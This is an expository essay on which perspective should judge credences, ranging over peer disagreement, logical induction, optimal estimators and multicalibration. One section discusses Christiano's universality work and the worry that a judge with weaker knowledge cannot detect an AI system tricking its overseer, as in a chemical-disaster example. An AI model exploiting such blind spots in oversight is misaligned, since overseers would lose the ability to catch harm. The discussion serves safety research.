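Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, though nobody knows this. It landed heads in six of its first ten tosses. Ines has studied those tosses, and her credence that the next one will be heads is 0.6. Bruno hasn't studied them, but his credence is 0.85 because he believes coins favour him. The table shows their expected Brier penalties from five perspectives.

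| Perspective | Credence in heads | Ines | Bruno |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective chance | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| What the ten tosses support | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Bruno's own view, after careful reflection | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Local statisticians, who treat every coin as fair | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| The owner, who has to bet on the toss and bought the coin in a joke shop | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

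In 2012 Pettigrew replaced truth and falsehood with objective chances in the usual accuracy argument for coherence. He showed that if someone's credences break the probability axioms, or a rule that ties credences to chances, some other set of credences is closer to every possible set of chances. But people rarely know the chances, and judging by them rewards Bruno for a lucky guess. Once the coin has landed, the chance that it landed heads is 1 or 0, even if nobody has looked, so judging by the chances is then the same as judging by the truth. A theorem always has chance 1, so judging by the chances also favours the program that prints the right answer about P and NP by luck.

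Judging by the evidence ranks Ines first, which seems fairer. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defines the evidential probability of a hypothesis as its probability given everything a person knows, starting from how plausible it was before any investigation. The figure of 0.58 assumes that every possible bias was equally plausible at the start, which someone could dispute. Williamson also uses ordinary probabilities, which give every theorem probability 1.

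Even outside mathematics, a rational judge may be unsure what the evidence supports, as in the case of Disa and the two spoons. Dorst adds that the judge may have misleading evidence about what her evidence supports.

In his 1987 and 1993 books, Richard Foley treats judgments of rationality as relative to a perspective, and gives special attention to the believer's own. For him, a belief is rational for someone if, after enough reflection, she would still regard holding it as a good way to get accurate beliefs. Foley accepts that people can meet this condition and be badly mistaken. Bruno meets the condition if he still believes in his luck with coins after thinking hard about it.

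The believer's own view has an advantage over any outsider's. *The Agential Point of View* (Sorgiovanni, 2019) defends a claim by the philosopher Tyler Burge about people who review their own reasoning. If a juror reasonably concludes that her belief in the defendant's guilt rests entirely on bad reasoning, it is immediately reasonable for her to drop the belief or look for new grounds. If she concludes the same about another juror's belief, it doesn't follow that he should drop it, because she may be wrong about what he believes. A criticism that starts from Bruno's own beliefs therefore bears directly on what he should think, while the statisticians' verdict may not.

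A community's view is easier for other people to consult, and it removes some individual eccentricities. Everett (2015) points out in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* that people ordinarily expect doctors to follow the protocols their peers agree on instead of their own theories. But astrologers also have a community with shared views, and someone choosing between two communities can't settle the matter by asking one of them.

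The last candidate is whoever must rely on the result. Everett thinks the right way to form a belief depends on what the belief is for. He and his brother race to estimate square roots in 30 seconds, and each wins about half the time. When they disagree, he suspends judgment until they check. He also has an old friend in philosophy who seems to be right about as often as he is, but when they disagree, Everett keeps his own view and argues for it.

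Everett argues that a person who has to bet on an answer should use all the evidence, including what her peers think. He thinks a person developing a theory should instead rely on her own assessment of the arguments, even if this makes her less likely to be right, because a field learns more when its members work independently. If he is right, a patient who has to choose a treatment and a researcher who wants to improve it could reasonably judge the same two doctors from different perspectives.

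The natural default for a decision seems to be the perspective of the person who has to make it, since she will act on her own beliefs anyway. But her conclusion may not satisfy anyone else. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of Google engineers who believe that their AI system serves its users' interests, while a user with different beliefs may disagree. The engineers can design the system to defer to the user's beliefs in such cases, but Christiano notes that the evaluation has to "bottom out somewhere". The person deciding might be Bruno, so a perspective can't be acceptable just because it belongs to the person deciding.

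### Self-endorsement

One weak condition is that someone judging from a perspective should expect that perspective's own credences to be the most accurate. Ines and Bruno both meet it, because under a strictly proper score every coherent judge who knows her own credences expects them to score best.

The same happens with whole methods of forming beliefs. In 2014 the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued that people can rationally use different standards to respond to the same evidence, and that each person regards her own standards as the most reliable guide to the truth. For example, a woman may know that she would have had different standards if she had grown up elsewhere. That needn't trouble her, because by her present standards the others are less reliable. If she had grown up elsewhere, she could have defended those other standards in the same way.

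Some rules fail the test. Suppose Nora's rule is to move towards the opinion of any trusted adviser who has the same evidence. Her adviser thinks people should keep their own opinions when they disagree. If Nora applies her rule to their dispute about how to handle disagreement, she moves towards his view, and if she moves far enough, she should start following it. If they then disagree about whether it will rain, her old rule requires her to change her credence and the new one requires her to keep it.

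Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that such views give incoherent advice and that this refutes them. He thinks the problem disappears if people compromise on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. Nora could repair her rule by adding that exception. Failing to endorse itself may be a good reason to reject a rule, but passing this test is very little evidence that a rule is good. Her adviser's rule never had the problem, yet it would let him ignore every expert he meets.

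### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

Bruno defends his credence by appealing to his luck with coins, which Ines disputes. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a rule called Independence to exclude such defences. Under this rule, when you decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief in that claim. Without such a rule, a non-expert could dismiss a whole field of experts on the grounds that they disagree with him and so must be wrong.

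In Christensen's main example, you and a friend each work out your shares of a restaurant bill in your heads. You have equally good track records, but you get $43 and she gets $45. If you set your own calculation aside, you have no reason to think you are more likely to be right than she is, so you should become much less confident in $43.

The rule matters especially for logical questions. Suppose the bill is $71.20, and you and your friend agreed to add a 20% tip, split the total equally and round up to the nearest dollar. Half the total is $42.72, so each share must be $43. If you rely fully on this reasoning, nothing your friend says can lower your credence in $43, just as a coherent judge can never doubt a theorem. To allow for mistakes in mental arithmetic, you have to set the reasoning partly aside even before she speaks. Independence therefore supports using a perspective that leaves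 a logical question open, even when the judge has already worked out the answer.

This doesn't require people to treat every disagreement as a tie. Suppose instead that you and your friend both use pen and paper and a calculator, check several times, and still get $43 and $45. Most people would stay confident of their own answer. Christensen's explanation doesn't depend on what that answer is. You know that you aren't joking, drunk or pretending to check, but you can't be as sure about your friend.

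Some made-up figures show why careful checking matters. Suppose each of you makes a slip in mental arithmetic one time in 20. Something stranger goes wrong with you one time in 10,000 and, as far as you can tell, with her one time in 1,000. When you disagree after mental arithmetic, slips explain nearly all the cases, and she is wrong only slightly more often than you are. If careful checking removes the slips, only the stranger errors remain, and she is wrong in about 10 cases out of 11, which you could have worked out before seeing the bill.

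Repeated disagreement can also favour one side. In another of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of claims, and the other 1% are right about only 1%. Suppose you know that yours is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it about one yes-or-no claim, and mistakes are independent, your credence in your almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to 0.60. If the two also disagree about a second, unrelated claim, the stranger's almanac is probably a bad one, and your credence in the first answer should rise to 0.93. After 17 contradictions in a row, it should be above 0.999. You can therefore judge the stranger's almanac less reliable than yours without assuming that any of your disputed answers is true.

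Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes people discard their original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. One person correctly arrives at 0.2, her peer mistakenly arrives at 0.8, and both then move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that the two should make equally large changes. Christensen replies that both have responded correctly to the disagreement, but the peer still has to correct his earlier mistake. A third person who can assess the evidence herself should end up below 0.5, because the two opinions balance each other and the evidence still supports a lower credence. So meeting in the middle doesn't by itself give two people a good perspective for judging either of them.

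### When too little is left

Some disputes are so broad that setting aside the disputed reasoning leaves very little to judge from. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that people should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. In one of his cases, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about a network of related moral, religious and factual questions. He suggests that if Ann sets all of these aside, there is no fact about how likely she thinks Beth is to be right, so she has no reason to treat Beth as a peer.

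Christensen isn't sure that so little is left, since Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He considers a more extreme case, in which a man in an aluminium foil hat says Elvis told him that only people in such hats can think straight. The man disputes nearly everything you believe, including that you are sane. If you had to change your mind whenever you lacked independent reason to think yourself more reliable, his disagreement would force you to give up almost all your beliefs.

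Christensen therefore prefers a rule on which you change your mind to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is *as* reliable as you are. As a dispute spreads to more subjects, you have less shared ground for thinking this, so you should change your mind less.

That lets you dismiss the man in the hat, but he can dismiss you in the same way, because people who disagree about nearly everything have the least reason to listen to each other. When two sets of beliefs differ this widely, a judge has no independent way to rank them, even as tied.

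Lord (2013) raises a different objection in *From Independence to Conciliationism*: people are often entitled to use their original reasons. Suppose you have moved into a home where letters still arrive for Adams, a former tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Under Independence, you may not dismiss her belief for that reason, but you may say that you have more evidence than she has. Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having this evidence but not the evidence itself.

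Restricting the rule to disagreements between peers avoids the problem with Priscilla. But the restricted rule can't explain why a student is wrong to dismiss his professor's reading of a text merely because he disagrees with it. Lord also thinks the restricted rule is false. If your roommate has all your evidence and still believes that Adams lives with you, you can reject his belief because of that evidence, without first finding out whether he is drunk.

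Lord may well be right about how people may defend their own beliefs. Finding a reference perspective for two people who disagree is a different task, because an argument that uses the disputed reasoning will convince only the person who already accepts that reasoning. Christensen also suggests setting aside only the disputed steps, to keep more shared ground. If your friend agrees that your share is $42.87 before rounding up but says this rounds up to $45, you can still use all the steps you agree on. Two mathematicians can likewise keep every lemma they both accept.

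Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, tries to say more exactly what the judge should set aside. In his example, Alicia learns from a reliable source that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. She correctly infers that Karla was born in May only if Layla was, and has credence 0.99 in this. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug, and that when she reasons about birthdays on this drug, 30% of her confident conclusions are wrong, even though she feels clear-headed. Her credence should fall to about 0.7.

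Christensen calls the 0.7 an independent hypothetical credence. Alicia finds it by treating herself as a measuring instrument and considering how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone with her record on this drug has confidently reached it.

Alicia would have to set aside more than the particular episode of reasoning she went through. The premises entail the conclusion, so if she could still use that fact, her credence would return to nearly 1. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, also notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either one episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning. Under Christensen's revised rule, people set aside all the direct support their evidence gives to the conclusion.

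People judging a belief can still use facts *about* the evidence and reasoning behind it. If the drug didn't affect thoughts about people whose names begin with K or L, Alicia could take that into account. If your friend at the restaurant is bad at calculating with sevens and today's bill contains three of them, you can use the bill to judge her reliability, even though you can't use it to show that the answer is $43.

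The revised rule may also answer a counterexample from Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). A reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about Peggy's whereabouts. Quinn, whom Boris doesn't know, says that Peggy isn't there. It seems reasonable for Boris to dismiss Quinn's claim, although he uses the disputed belief to do so. Moon would add exceptions to the rule, but Christensen thinks Boris doesn't need them. Boris knows that a reliable source made the claim, that an unknown one denied it, and that the reliable source also gave evidence against the unknown one. Beliefs formed in circumstances like these are usually accurate, whatever they are about.

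An independent hypothetical credence could serve as a reference perspective on a theorem, since people who disagree about the theorem may still agree on how often similar reasoning goes wrong. But they would also have to agree on which reasoning counts as similar.

### Starting points that converge

A perspective may also seem more acceptable if people with different starting points would end up agreeing with it. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this happens. If two coherent people agree about which events have probability zero, and both update on the same endless stream of observations, then each gives probability 1 to their two forecasts of all later observations becoming arbitrarily close to each other.

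Suppose Priya starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Karl starts with Beta(10,1), the beliefs Priya would have after seeing nine heads in a row. Someone who starts with Beta(a,b) and sees h heads in n tosses has credence (a + h)/(a + b + n) that the next toss will be heads. Dora is certain that the chance of heads is 0.9.

| Tosses so far | Priya | Karl | Dora |
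|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.5004 | 0.90 |

Karl and Dora begin with nearly the same credence in heads, but only Karl learns from the tosses. Dora gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses a probability of about 1 in 190 billion trillion. Even if she sees that result, she can conclude only that something extraordinary has happened, not that she was wrong about the coin, because she gave every other bias a probability of zero.

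This suggests that a judge shouldn't rule out in advance any possibility that other people have reason to take seriously. The condition is sensible but weaker than it may look, because the theorem sets no limit on how long agreement will take. After any number of tosses, some starting points will still be far from agreement. For example, someone who starts with Beta(1000,1) still has credence 0.95 in heads after 50 heads in 100 tosses.

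Agreeing on what has probability zero is also demanding when there are infinitely many possibilities. Priya spreads her credence over a continuum of biases, so she gives probability zero to the bias being exactly 0.9, while Dora is certain that it is 0.9. Even when two people converge, they may do so only because they share an assumption, such as that the tosses don't influence each other.

The theorem doesn't help with logical questions. Coherent people who are certain of the axioms of arithmetic already agree on every theorem, so they have nothing to converge on. Even if we could apply it to personally possible worlds, where two mathematicians can start with credences of 0.7 and 0.4 in Goldbach's conjecture, it would guarantee agreement only in the limit. After checking a million even numbers, both may be almost certain that the next one is the sum of two primes and still disagree about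 whether *all* of them are. A single question, such as whether 3,001 is prime, has no endless stream of observations to learn from.

A judge can check whether her verdict depends on her starting credence. The judge who ranked Tester above Guesser would have done so from any starting credence up to about 0.88. Many people who wouldn't accept her credence therefore have a reason to accept her ranking.

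### Judging from a weaker perspective

Always using the best-informed perspective as the judge makes epistemic dominance harder to achieve, because E1 has to know every fact that the judge knows.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano wants to limit the inputs and outputs of the people in HCH so that nothing they read makes them behave badly. But the limits would take away some knowledge and skills that people can use only on long inputs. The limited system then couldn't be universal from the perspective of someone who still has that knowledge, even if the limits seem harmless.

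Christiano therefore considers judging such a system from an impoverished perspective, one that lacks the same knowledge. He would then have to show that this perspective is good enough for people to feel safe. He sees a risk of begging the question, because it is unclear which perspective he should use to show this. He thinks the approach is probably all right, but subtle.

A commenter objected that people shouldn't trust a perspective weaker than their own by default, and that Christiano hadn't given them a reason to do so. If a system seems from the weaker perspective to be unable to trick its overseer, either it is unable to, or the perspective is too weak to reveal the trick.

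Christiano answered with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect an AI system to have good results. He thinks you should be pretty happy about this. The system might cause a chemical disaster that anyone who knew chemistry would have predicted, but overall you should expect not to have a safety problem.

The judge in this example may be less vulnerable than she seems. Suppose C plans to mix two cleaning products, knowing they produce a poisonous gas, but A doesn't know this. If C has correctly predicted hundreds of reactions, even a judge who knows no chemistry would believe C about the gas once she learned what C believed. A therefore wouldn't dominate C from her perspective, and she wouldn't have approved the system.

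The danger comes from beliefs that the judge would dismiss as guesses but a chemist would recognise as sound. If C derived its belief from a chemical principle and has no record of predictions, the judge may have no reason to trust it. The chemist would foresee the disaster and would be foolish to rely on the judge's approval.

Christiano finds this kind of conclusion unsatisfactory. He told the commenter that a good definition should never leave people with a result about what they would expect if they knew less chemistry. But he sees a possible use for weaker perspectives in proofs that a system is safe, because putting everything a person knows into a proof is too hard.

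In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano calls the definition's dependence on E an "artifact" of how he built it. He hopes a better definition would avoid this dependence, probably by using the idea of justified belief directly. But he considers this a hard problem on which philosophers haven't made enough progress for his purposes, and he has no immediate plan for solving it.

Evan Hubinger has defended letting dominance depend on a judge. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, at first took Christiano to mean that people needn't worry about a risk they can't see, even if they could have seen it by being smarter or more thorough, and he strongly disagreed. Hubinger reminded him that dominance requires much more than the judge's present approval, because her trust in A has to survive any finite amount of information about what A and C believe. If it does, no further research into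 their beliefs would convince her there is a risk. Shimi found this a much better reason but still wasn't sure it was enough, because it depends on the judge's perspective.

Dora's certainty about the coin shows why he was right to hesitate. Suppose E1 always gives heads a credence of 0.9, while E2 has watched 10,000 tosses and has a credence of 0.5. No evidence about the coin, and nothing she learns about E1 or E2, could change Dora's own credence of 0.9, so from her perspective E1 dominates E2 on the next toss. Priya would move to about 0.5 once she learned E2's credence and how E2 had reached it, so from her perspective E1 doesn't dominate E2. Hubinger's defence is therefore persuasive only for a judge who, like Priya, would stop trusting E1 if she learned something that counted against it.

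## Replacing one perspective with a class of bounded judges

Dora, who is certain that a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, will never find fault with someone who always gives heads a credence of 0.9. If the coin is fair, other people can find the fault by betting against that credence. So we could require that no judge in some large class can find a systematic fault in a set of beliefs, instead of relying on a single judge. The class has to exclude judges who know every theorem, because they would find fault with anyone who is unsure of one. Several theories exclude them by limiting the judges' computing power.

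Suppose the judge who believes that numbers ending in 1 are nearly always prime has credence 0.9 for each such number, and will buy or sell at 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. A trader sells her a ticket on 3,001, waits until someone has checked the number, then sells her one on 3,011, and so on. He loses 10 cents on each prime and gains 90 cents on each composite number. The first two numbers are prime, so he starts by losing 20 cents, but only four of the first ten are prime, and by then he has made $5. Every third number on the list is divisible by 3, so he never loses more than twice in a row, and his gains grow without limit if she never changes her mind.

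### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* turns this kind of bet into a requirement on beliefs about logic and mathematics. Each day, a reasoner assigns credences to logical statements, and each credence is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps publishing theorems. A trader is a method for deciding what to buy and sell each day, given the day's number and all the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is polynomial in n.

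Many tickets depend on statements that nobody has settled, so the definition values each ticket under every assignment of true and false to the statements that fits the published theorems by the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". A trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days and all these assignments, the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains don't. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

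Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and makes 50 cents on every ticket from then on. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each spends $5. Once "A or B" is a published theorem, the tickets are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

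Both cases resemble a Dutch book, but in an ordinary Dutch book the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the victim doesn't. Here the trader has to find its bets efficiently, and the reasoner may lose money as long as the losses don't grow without limit. Hacking's proposal also weakened the Dutch book argument, but it gave little guidance on what credence to have in an implication one suspects but hasn't proved. Logical induction constrains those credences too, at least in the long run.

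The definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could always profit from a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. If the orders change continuously, a trader that goes from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

### Building a market that no efficient trader can beat

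The proof that logical inductors exist is a construction in three parts. The first part, MarketMaker, takes one trader's strategy as input and sets prices to counter that trader. Suppose the trader orders 10 × (0.6 − price) tickets, with the price in dollars. At 40 cents the trader buys two tickets, and at 80 cents it sells two. At 60 cents it doesn't trade, so MarketMaker sets the price at 60 cents.

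With many statements, the price of one ticket can affect the orders for another. MarketMaker starts from a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the range from $0 to $1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. MarketMaker searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

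The second part, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a given budget. The third, TradingFirm, combines all the efficient traders into one. It adds the kth trader on its list on day k, and runs a separate copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the firm can't lose more than $2 in total.

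No efficient trader can exploit the prices. If one could, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies could lose the firm at most $2, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too. That is impossible, because MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm makes less than $1.

### What a logical inductor learns

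Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves it for that n, but the run may take far longer than n days. Even so, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise the price would fall below, say, 95 cents infinitely often, and a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents.

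The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. *Logical Induction* compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results that he started to trust new ones. The reasoner also learns how statements are connected. Even if it can't predict which of the three outputs the program will give, its prices for them will add up to about $1.

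Some questions have no pattern that an efficient method can use. If this is true of certain very distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% credence to each statement that such a digit is a 7. If it kept selling tickets for 8 cents that pay $1 when the statement is true, a trader could buy them and make an average of 2 cents on each.

This also gives a form of calibration. Suppose a logical inductor prices infinitely many statements at around 80 cents, and the axioms prove or disprove each one. If the proportion that are true converges, it converges to around 80%. This condition matters because one unpredictable digit of π could determine the answers to a billion consecutive questions. A credence of 0.5 in each would be sensible, but the statements would be all true or all false, so the reasoner's record would look poor for a long time. The guarantee is stronger when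 an efficient method can work out the previous answers before the next forecast is due, because the average difference between the prices and the truth then shrinks to zero.

A logical inductor's trust in its later self also means that its present credence in a statement approaches its best estimate of its credence on a given later day. It can't go on expecting to become more confident, because a trader could buy tickets now and sell them later at the higher price. It also copes with statements about its own prices. If each statement in a series has the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

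### How long the learning takes

None of these results specifies when the learning will happen, and *Logical Induction* proves that no general answer is possible. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price failed to stay above after the computed day. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable statement never approaches $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. We could therefore decide whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible for theories that include basic arithmetic.

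The criterion is also unaffected by anything that happens on only finitely many days. If we take a logical inductor and set all its prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which surveys research problems in AI safety, adds that the theory doesn't give useful estimates of how much computing a reasoner needs for a task, or any upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. The construction is far too slow to use, and nobody can direct its computation toward a particular question.

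Two logical inductors could disagree about Goldbach's conjecture forever. If the conjecture is true, each of its cases is a theorem, so every logical inductor eventually prices the next case near $1. But if the axioms can't prove the conjecture itself, each inductor's price for it approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1. The theorems about logical induction don't specify one value for all inductors.

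### The lowest average error

Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) limits computing power in a different way, by comparing average errors. It starts with a car whose licence plate is 7614829. A friend who is only guessing bets you that the number is composite, at odds of 10 to 1 in your favour. About 6.3% of numbers of that size are prime. You can quickly check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, which raises the probability that it is prime to 0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 24%. (Kosoy rounds and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking if that probability is above 1 in 11, so you accept, but you lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

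To say what makes 22% a sensible credence, Kosoy considers a whole family of yes-or-no questions, together with a probability distribution for each size of question, k. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is a program P that answers with credences, runs in time polynomial in k, and satisfies the following condition for every other such program Q:

average Brier penalty of P ≤ average Brier penalty of Q + ε(k).

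In the simplest version, ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. Q may do better on some questions, but no efficient program can keep a noticeable advantage on average.

These credences behave much like ordinary probabilities. When an optimal estimator gives questions a credence between 0.6 and 0.7, the answer is yes for approximately 60% to 70% of them, as long as such questions aren't too rare. If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their optimal estimators (in a slightly different sense of "optimal") is an optimal estimator for whether either property holds. Kosoy proves similar results for conditional credences and for questions that are independent as far as an efficient program can detect.

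Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, we can construct yes-or-no questions that all have definite answers, but on which no efficient program does noticeably better than it would by giving "yes" a probability of 1/2 every time.

Optimal estimators for the same questions must also nearly agree. Suppose P and Q are both optimal, and consider a third program that averages their credences. Its average Brier penalty is lower than the mean of theirs by a quarter of the average squared difference between P and Q. If P and Q typically differed by 0.2, the third program would improve on that mean by 0.2²/4 = 0.01, so P and Q couldn't both be optimal. Optimal estimators may still disagree sharply about a particular question if such disagreements are rare.

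Proving that a given program is optimal is often hard, because it requires showing that no other efficient program beats it. Kosoy has two general existence results, which use a weaker notion of a negligible difference. One allows the program a short hint, which may depend on the size of the questions but not on the particular question. An optimal estimator then always exists because the hint can be the best short program, though this reason is rather unhelpful.

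The other result covers families of questions where a computer can efficiently generate random questions along with reliable estimates of their answers. These questions may still be hard to answer from the question alone. The estimator generates many examples, tests all programs up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest error. Testing every program would be far too slow in practice.

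Kosoy is less confident than the logical inductors' designers that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability. People can settle a bet about 7,614,829 in a predictable amount of time, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether an odd perfect number exists (an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors). The standard axioms of set theory can't settle whether any set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kosoy restricts the theory to families of questions, so the theory doesn't have to give these sentences a credence, but it also can't help two mathematicians who disagree about one of them.

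### Forecasts that a test can't tell from reality

A third approach is to judge a forecaster by whether anyone could tell the predictions from reality. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) borrows this idea from cryptography, where a code can be good enough if no efficient program can tell its output from random noise.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic procedure. A test takes a randomly drawn person and an outcome, such as whether that person repaid a loan, and outputs "yes" or "no". The outcome is either real or simulated by tossing a coin weighted according to the forecast for that person. The forecasts pass if, for every test in a chosen class, the probability of a "yes" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes. This doesn't require knowing the true probability that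 a particular person will repay, which is useful because we can only observe whether they do.

A forecaster gives each of 400 borrowers a credence of 0.5 that they will repay, and 200 of them do, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But some of the borrowers are homeowners, some are self-employed, and some are both.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | First forecast | After one correction | After two |
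|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners, self-employed | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Homeowners, not self-employed | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Others, self-employed | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Others, not self-employed | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Of the 200 homeowners, 120 repaid, so a forecast of 0.5 is too low for them. A test that returns "yes" for every homeowner who repaid does so for 30% of the real outcomes but only 25% of the simulated ones. The forecast seems accurate for the self-employed at first, because 100 of the 200 repaid.

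The first correction adds 0.1 to every homeowner's forecast, which reveals an error among the self-employed. Of these, 100 still have a forecast of 0.5, but only 40 of those 100 repaid. The original forecasts were too low for self-employed homeowners and too high for other self-employed borrowers, and the two errors had cancelled out. The second correction lowers every remaining forecast of 0.5 to 0.4. The forecasts are now right at each value, both among homeowners and among the self-employed.

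This stronger condition is multicalibration. Forecasts are multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within each group, about 60% of the people with a forecast of 0.6 have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes it as a protection against discrimination, since a lender's forecasts could otherwise be right on average but consistently too low for some group. Multicalibration roughly corresponds to letting each test use the person's forecast as well as the outcome.

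The corrections must eventually stop, because each one lowers the average Brier penalty. Shifting the forecasts for a fraction s of the borrowers by d, so that their average matches the share who repaid, lowers the penalty by s × d². In the example, each correction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, from 0.25 to 0.245 and then to 0.24. If we ignore errors below 0.1 and sets with less than a quarter of the borrowers, each correction lowers the penalty by at least 0.0025. The penalty starts at 0.25 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 100 corrections.

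This is why the main theorem in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* is about large groups. For any collection of such groups, there is a multicalibrated forecaster that is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups, whatever the true probabilities are. In the example, the corrected forecaster needs only the definition of a homeowner and two numbers. A real lender would have to estimate the corrections from past borrowers, and small groups may not include enough of them.

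Two forecasters can both pass the tests and still disagree about every borrower. Suppose half the borrowers in each row of the table have never missed a payment, and a second forecaster knows which ones. Among homeowners, 90% of borrowers with clean records repay and 30% of the rest do. Among non-homeowners, the figures are 70% and 10%. The second forecaster predicts these rates, which differ from the first forecaster's corrected predictions by 0.3 for every borrower. Both forecasters are multicalibrated for homeowners and for the self-employed, but the second has an average Brier penalty of 0.15 and the first has 0.24. The tests detect what the first forecaster is missing only if borrowers with clean records are added to the list of groups.

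The same criterion works for mathematical questions. Tester gives a credence of 0.65 to every number that passes his five divisions, including numbers divisible by 17. Suppose a test returns "yes" when such a number is divisible by 17 and the outcome is "prime". Near 3,000, it never returns "yes" for real outcomes, but it does for about 1.5% of simulated ones. So Tester fails if we include this test and set ε at 1%, even though his forecasts are calibrated overall. Adding the test has much the same effect as comparing Tester with Checker, whom Tester did not dominate because Checker divides by 17.

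Dwork and colleagues also vary how much access a test has to the forecaster. A test might be given only the person and the outcome, or also the forecast for that person. Stricter tests can also use forecasts for other people, available on request, or the forecaster's program. Dwork and colleagues construct forecasters that pass at every level. For the stricter levels, they prove that any forecaster that passes must have a certain amount of complexity, assuming certain computational problems are hard.

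### From beliefs to choices

People usually want accurate beliefs so that they can make good choices, and the same idea can apply to choices themselves. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) look for a theory of rational choice that doesn't assume logical omniscience. They point out that this assumption is unrealistic, and that it can also be contradictory when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent.

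For example, suppose a machine runs a copy of your decision procedure to determine which of two boxes it chooses, then puts $1 in the other. If you were logically omniscient, you would know which box the copy chose, and you would take the one with the dollar. But you follow the same procedure as the copy, so you must choose the same box, which is empty. Something similar can happen in any game where the players predict each other.

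In this theory, a hypothesis gives the agent advice and predicts how much reward the agent will get by following it. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow the ones whose advice yields the high rewards they predict.

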